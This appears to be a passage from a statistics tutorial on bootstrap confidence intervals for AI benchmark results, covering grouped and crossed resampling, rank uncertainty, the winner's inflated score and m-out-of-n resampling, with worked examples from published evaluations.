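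More attempts per task would hardly help, because a seventh attempt at a task that a model always fails provides almost no information. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Adding new tasks does reduce the uncertainty. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. The influence of individual tasks can also be seen without a bootstrap. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed RE-Bench, a set of five tasks on which the model did very well.

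Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, which is the right remedy for this uncertainty.

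METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equally good. METR notes that the error of a comparison is a bit smaller than the separate intervals suggest, because a family that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Drawing the same families for both models in each resample and recording the ratio of their horizons would measure that error directly.

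The human times are also a sample, since another group of engineers would have taken more or less time. When ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty to the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the intervals became 14% wider.

### Crossed groups

In the cases above, every text belongs to one group at each level. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), the groups cut across each other. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal state in words. The researchers asked the oracle to name the secret word in each of 20 copies of a model, each trained to keep one word secret. They combined every secret word with 100 prompts for the secretive model and three questions for the oracle, which gave 6,000 samples. They compared five ways of attaching a confidence level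 to the oracle's answers.

Two samples can share a word, a prompt or a question. Grouping by word ignores the shared prompts, and grouping by prompt ignores the shared words. A *crossed* bootstrap redraws all of them at once:

1. Draw 20 words, 100 prompts and three questions, each with replacement.
2. Count each sample as many times as the product of its three counts. If a trial draws the word twice, the prompt once and the question three times, the sample counts six times.
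3. Recompute the comparison, and repeat.

The method tends to overstate the error slightly because the noise specific to each sample is counted in each of three redraws. With 6,000 samples, this noise is usually small compared with the differences between words.

Torrielli and colleagues report that the oracle's accuracy varies by an order of magnitude from one secret word to another. One oracle had a free-text accuracy of 41%. Redrawing the 6,000 samples individually gives a standard error of 0.6 points. If the accuracies of the 20 words have a standard deviation of 20 points, the real standard error is at least 20/√20, or 4.5 points.

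The main confidence intervals in the paper come from redrawing single samples, so they are too narrow for any claim about other secret words. For the paper's conclusions about which method is better, Torrielli and colleagues also ran the two grouped bootstraps, with 1,000 trials each. They checked seven comparisons between methods on four oracles. When they redrew only the words, 27 of the 28 results held in every trial. When they redrew words, prompts and questions together, 24 held in every trial, and the least stable result held in 98.0% of trials. The comparisons are stable because every method is tested on the same words, so a hard word affects both methods being compared.

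### Three or four groups

Using only three questions is a weakness of that experiment. On average, one trial in nine draws the same question all three times, so its result depends entirely on that question. We can't learn much from three questions about how results vary across questions, however a program resamples them.

A grouped bootstrap is unreliable when there are only three or four top-level groups. Suppose model A leads by 1, 3 and 5 points on three document collections. A trial draws the lowest collection all three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the 95% percentile interval is 1, and likewise the upper end is 5. With three groups of equal size, this interval always runs from the lowest group's lead to the highest group's lead.

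If the group leads scatter symmetrically around the population lead, each is equally likely to fall above or below it. All three fall on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, and the interval then misses the population lead, so the nominal 95% interval has a coverage of 75%. An interval of 1.96 bootstrap standard errors to either side does no better, because with three groups the standard error is about 18% too small and the multiplier of 1.96 is far too small.

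A percentile interval for an average over equal groups cannot extend below the lowest group average or above the highest. Its coverage is therefore at most 87.5% with four groups and 93.8% with five, and running more trials cannot raise it to 95%.

A t interval on the group averages better reflects the uncertainty. With three groups, the multiplier is 4.30. The leads of 1, 3 and 5 have a standard deviation of 2, so the interval is 3 ± 4.30 × 2/√3, or −2.0 to 8.0 points. It is wide because three collections provide very little evidence about a fourth. The calculation assumes that the group leads roughly follow a bell curve, which can't be checked with only three numbers.

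Another option is to treat the groups as fixed, resample texts within each group, and draw no conclusions about other groups. In that case, it helps to report each group's result separately. Wang and colleagues built their 200 contexts in five batches and report that the models ranked in the same order in all five, which is more informative than a bootstrap over five batches would be.

### Picking the unit

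The bootstrap should resample whatever would be drawn anew if somebody repeated the evaluation. A second version of the proposal benchmark would start from new sets of papers, so the unit to resample is the context. The models and the judge would be the same, so the bootstrap keeps them fixed.

When units are nested, it is enough to resample the outermost one that would change in a new evaluation, keeping everything inside each unit drawn. A new METR suite, for example, would have new task families, and with them new tasks and attempts, so resampling families is enough. When units are crossed, as with secret words and prompts, all those that would change need to be resampled together.

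What to resample depends on the claim. A company that will test every future model on the same 228 tasks, and cares only about those tasks, should keep the tasks fixed and resample the attempts. The intervals will be much narrower than if it resampled the tasks, but they will apply only to accuracy on that benchmark.

It can be defensible to resample either of two units, such as the question or the exam paper it came from. Running the bootstrap both ways is quick. If resampling the larger units gives a clearly wider interval, and there are at least a few dozen of them, that is the interval to report.

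## Which model ranks first

Papers that compare more than two models often report the share of bootstrap trials in which each one came first. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out the grammatical structure of each sentence along with its words. The largest experiment compared five models on 11 multiple-choice tasks. TGTree, a syntactic model, had the best average, and Pause-2 was close behind. Pause-2 uses no grammar but reads two filler tokens after every ordinary one, so it does about as much computation as TGTree. Pause-1 reads one filler token after each.

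The researchers ran 10,000 trials, each of which redrew the 11 tasks, and then repeated the analysis without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Average accuracy | First place, all tasks | First place, without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGTree | 55.88% | 52.18% | 27.00% |
| Pause-2 | 55.80% | 42.27% | 67.30% |
| Pause-1 | 55.17% | 5.55% | 5.70% |

The 52.18% figure mostly reflects the size of TGTree's lead relative to its standard error, and is not the probability that TGTree is the best model.

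### The share of trials that a model wins

Let g be model A's observed lead over model B, SE its standard error, and z = g/SE. In the bootstrap trials, the resampled lead roughly follows a bell curve with centre g and standard deviation SE. A wins a trial if the resampled lead is above zero, which means that it falls less than z standard errors below the centre. Therefore

share of trials won by A ≈ Φ(z),

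where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, derive the same approximation.

The formula explains the reversal in the table. TGTree's average lead over Pause-2 is 0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.63 points due to differences between tasks, so z is 0.12 and Φ(z) is 55%. TGTree won 55% of the trials that either model won. It leads by 4.16 points on BoolQ and trails by an average of 0.33 points on the other ten tasks. Without BoolQ, z is −0.61 and the formula gives 27%, while TGTree's actual share was 29%.

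Suppose that A and B are equally good in the population. Over repeated evaluation sets, g varies around zero with standard deviation SE, so z follows a standard normal distribution. A's share is below u whenever z is below Φ⁻¹(u), which happens with probability u, so the share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Adding questions doesn't help, because g and SE both shrink as 1/√N, so their ratio keeps the same distribution. Even with a million questions, A wins more than 90% of the trials on a tenth of evaluation sets, and B does on another tenth. On average, the model with the higher score wins 75% of the trials, although each model would come first on half of all fresh evaluation sets.

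Two equal systems split the bootstrap trials between 40–60 and 60–40 on only 20% of evaluation sets, so an even split is a poor sign of equality. This weakens the reasoning in *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of search-engine leaderboards, which ran 1,000 trials and suggested that a leaderboard might be exhausted if many top systems had similar chances of ranking first.

### Why the paired test still works

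The significance test depends on this even spread. The 95% percentile interval for A's lead excludes zero when A wins more than 97.5% or less than 2.5% of the bootstrap trials. If the models are equal, A's share of wins falls in those two ranges on 5% of evaluation sets, which is the intended false positive rate. Apart from ties, A's share is 1 minus the one-sided bootstrap p-value, and a valid p-value must be evenly spread when there is no difference.

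Turning the share into a probability that A is better requires an assumption about how plausible each true lead is beforehand. If every lead is equally likely, including one of 50 points, Bayes' rule gives Φ(z). But competing models usually differ by little. If true leads are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one SE, the probability is Φ(z/√2), so a 90% share corresponds to an 82% probability that A is better. With a standard deviation of half an SE, it corresponds to 72%.

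*What Comes Next?* (2026) tested 32 combinations of models that continue a story, and resampled 900 story transitions 20,000 times. The leader beat the runner-up in 89.11% of the resamples and came first overall in 88.14%. The paper correctly calls these figures "resampling frequencies, not posterior probabilities". Two equally good systems would produce a split at least as lopsided as 89 to 11 on 22% of evaluation sets.

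### The winner's score is too high

Choosing the model with the highest score also selects for luck. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the absolute gap, so when two models are equally accurate, it overstates the winner's true accuracy by SE/√(2π), or 0.40 SE, on average. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with a standard error of 1.14 points, that is 0.45 points. With the same standard error for every pair, the overstatement would be about 1.2 points for ten equally accurate models and about 2.0 for a hundred.

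*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much public leaderboards overstate the top score. In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, two of the 173 systems tied for first with 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. This comparison is rough because the overstatement probably differed for each earlier record, but it suggests that many of the records could have been due to luck.

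They also checked the overstatement directly on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on a random half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The top model's score was 2.38 points too high on average, and their correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. The 2.38-point error is larger than it would be on the full benchmarks, because halving the tasks increases the overstatement by about 40%.

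### Why the ordinary bootstrap misjudges a maximum

The bootstrap can estimate the overstatement by averaging, over trials, the winning model's score in the trial minus its score on the full evaluation set. For two models, this average is SE × φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

If the models are equal, the true overstatement is SE × φ(0), or 0.40 SE. But z is random and doesn't approach zero as N grows, so the estimate doesn't converge to this value and is therefore *inconsistent*. The estimate is always too low, and its average over evaluation sets is 1/√2, or 71%, of the true overstatement. The trials treat the observed gap between two equal models as real, so they underestimate how much luck raised the winner's score. Xu and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they simulated a benchmark with 173 models. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average,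 and the ordinary bootstrap removed 68% of that excess.

The bootstrap also distorts the models' ranks. In Hall and Miller's example with five equally good models, one scores one standard error too high by luck. Its rank averages 1.95 across the bootstrap trials, but would average 3 across fresh evaluation sets. Its rank also varies less across the trials than it would across fresh sets.

The bootstrap also fails for the largest value in a sample. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) gives a short proof. A resample contains the largest of N observations with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 63% as N grows. About 63% of resamples therefore have the same maximum, while the true distribution of the maximum is smooth.

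### Drawing fewer texts

Bickel, Götze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling fewer than n observations*, studied a remedy, the n-out-of-N bootstrap with n much smaller than N. A smaller resample only rescales the error for distances between models, but it changes the result for rankings. The resampled lead spreads √(N/n) times as widely around the same centre, so A ranks first in a fraction Φ(z√(n/N)) of the trials.

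If n/N is tiny, equal models each win about half the trials, as they should. If n is also large, a model with a real lead still wins nearly all of them. The theory therefore requires that n grow without limit while n/N shrinks to zero. A real evaluation set has a fixed N, so the choice of n is a compromise between a large n and a small n/N. The table shows the effect of n for N = 1,000, using the 3-point lead from the earlier example. Its last column gives the average estimate of the overstatement for two equal models, after the usual rescaling by √(n/N).

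| Texts per trial (n) | Trials won with a 3-point lead | Middle 90% of shares for equal models | Share of overstatement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 5% to 95% | 71% |
| 500 | 97% | 12% to 88% | 82% |
| 100 | 80% | 30% to 70% | 95% |
| 32 | 68% | 38% to 62% | 98% |

Smaller resamples give equally good models more similar chances of ranking first, but they make a better model less likely to rank first. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true accuracies of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better model came first in 96.9% of trials with resamples of 268 tasks, but in only 80.8% with resamples of 41. The winner's score needed almost no correction, but the smaller resamples led to one of 0.8 points.

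Bickel and Sakov (2008), in *On the choice of m in the m out of n bootstrap*, analysed a rule that chooses n from the data, and applied it to confidence bounds for extremes. Dalitz and Lögler (2024), in *moonboot*, describe the steps:

1. Try a series of sizes, each three-quarters of the one before. For N = 1,000, these are 1,000, 750, 563, 422 and so on.
2. At each size, run the bootstrap and rescale the deviations from the observed statistic so that the sizes are comparable. For an average, this means multiplying by √n.
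3. Measure the largest vertical distance between the cumulative distributions for each pair of neighbouring sizes.
4. Choose the size at which this distance is smallest.

The distribution should stop changing with n where the method works. The measured distances include simulation error, so the choice can vary between runs unless there are many trials.

Other rules give different resample sizes. Hall and Miller choose n so that the bootstrap's rank probabilities match the estimated true ones. In a ranking of 75 Australian schools by exam results, they drew 35.5% of each school's results, which made the intervals for the ranks 58% longer on average. Xu and colleagues set n to N^0.9. In their simulations with closely spaced models, every exponent from 0.4 to 0.9 gave a typical error within 8% of the best. When 100 models were exactly equal, however, N^0.9 was about 50% worse than the best choice.

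No choice of n works for every gap. Hall and Miller's proof requires each true gap to be either far smaller than the standard error on N texts or far larger than the standard error on n texts. In the running example, with N = 1,000 and n = 100, those standard errors are 1.1 and 3.6 points, so gaps of one to four points are the difficult ones. Such gaps are common near the top of a leaderboard. Dalitz and Lögler prefer the ordinary bootstrap wherever it is consistent, because smaller resamples tend to be less accurate. It is consistent for the gap between two models chosen in advance.

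I would therefore use smaller resamples to check a ranking or correct the winner's score, but not to decide whether one model is better than another. Even for correcting the winner's score, they improve only modestly on the ordinary bootstrap. In the simulation with 173 models, the typical error of that score was 1.97 points without correction, 1.62 with the ordinary bootstrap and 1.55 with smaller resamples.

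### What to report

The gap between the leader and each rival, with a paired interval, is more useful than a first-place frequency. For TGTree and Pause-2, a t interval on the 11 task differences runs from −1.4 to 1.6 points, and without BoolQ it runs from −1.6 to 1.0. In both cases the average difference is small and its direction is unknown, although the first-place frequencies suggested that removing BoolQ changed the winner.

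A frequency of 100%, like the one Wang and colleagues found for their ranking on research proposals, is also weak evidence of a large lead, because even a trivial gap would produce it on a large enough evaluation set.

A range of plausible ranks for each model summarizes a long leaderboard well. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders' 80% ranges both run from 1 to 6, and Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in the top group. At the more usual 95% level, the group grows to 24 systems, so the leaderboard looks much less decisive. Each range's confidence level applies to one model alone, so the chance that all 173 ranges are right is lower.

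*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a competition to detect false statements by models that describe images. It reports rank ranges and the share of trials in which each team beat the next. For neighbouring top teams in English, this share was 0.32 to 0.45. By the formula above, a team with a higher score should win more than half the trials, so either ties were common or the official order depended on something other than the resampled score.

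Comparing many models also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/k, 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, and it never finds fewer differences than using 0.05/k for every test.

The syntactic study reports uncorrected p-values and labels them exploratory. TGTree was significantly better than Pause-2 on BoolQ and significantly worse on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion. After Holm's correction over the 11 tasks, the BoolQ result is still significant, but the HellaSwag result is not, because its p-value is 0.014 and would have to be below 0.005.

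With 32 systems, *What Comes Next?* had 496 pairs to compare, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.0001. Estimating a p-value that small by counting would take about a million trials, by the earlier rule of 100/p. The paper instead calculated its p-values from the bootstrap standard errors, which takes far fewer trials but relies on the bell curve being accurate far out in its tails.

The bootstrap can also produce intervals that hold for all pairs at once. In each trial, one divides the distance between each resampled gap and its observed value by that gap's standard error, and records the largest result. The 95th percentile of these maximums then replaces 1.96 in every interval. This works even when models are tied, because the deviations are measured from the observed gaps and do not depend on which model wins.

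These intervals directly give a range of possible ranks for each model. If 3 of 20 models are clearly better than a given model and 5 are clearly worse, its rank is between 4 and 15.
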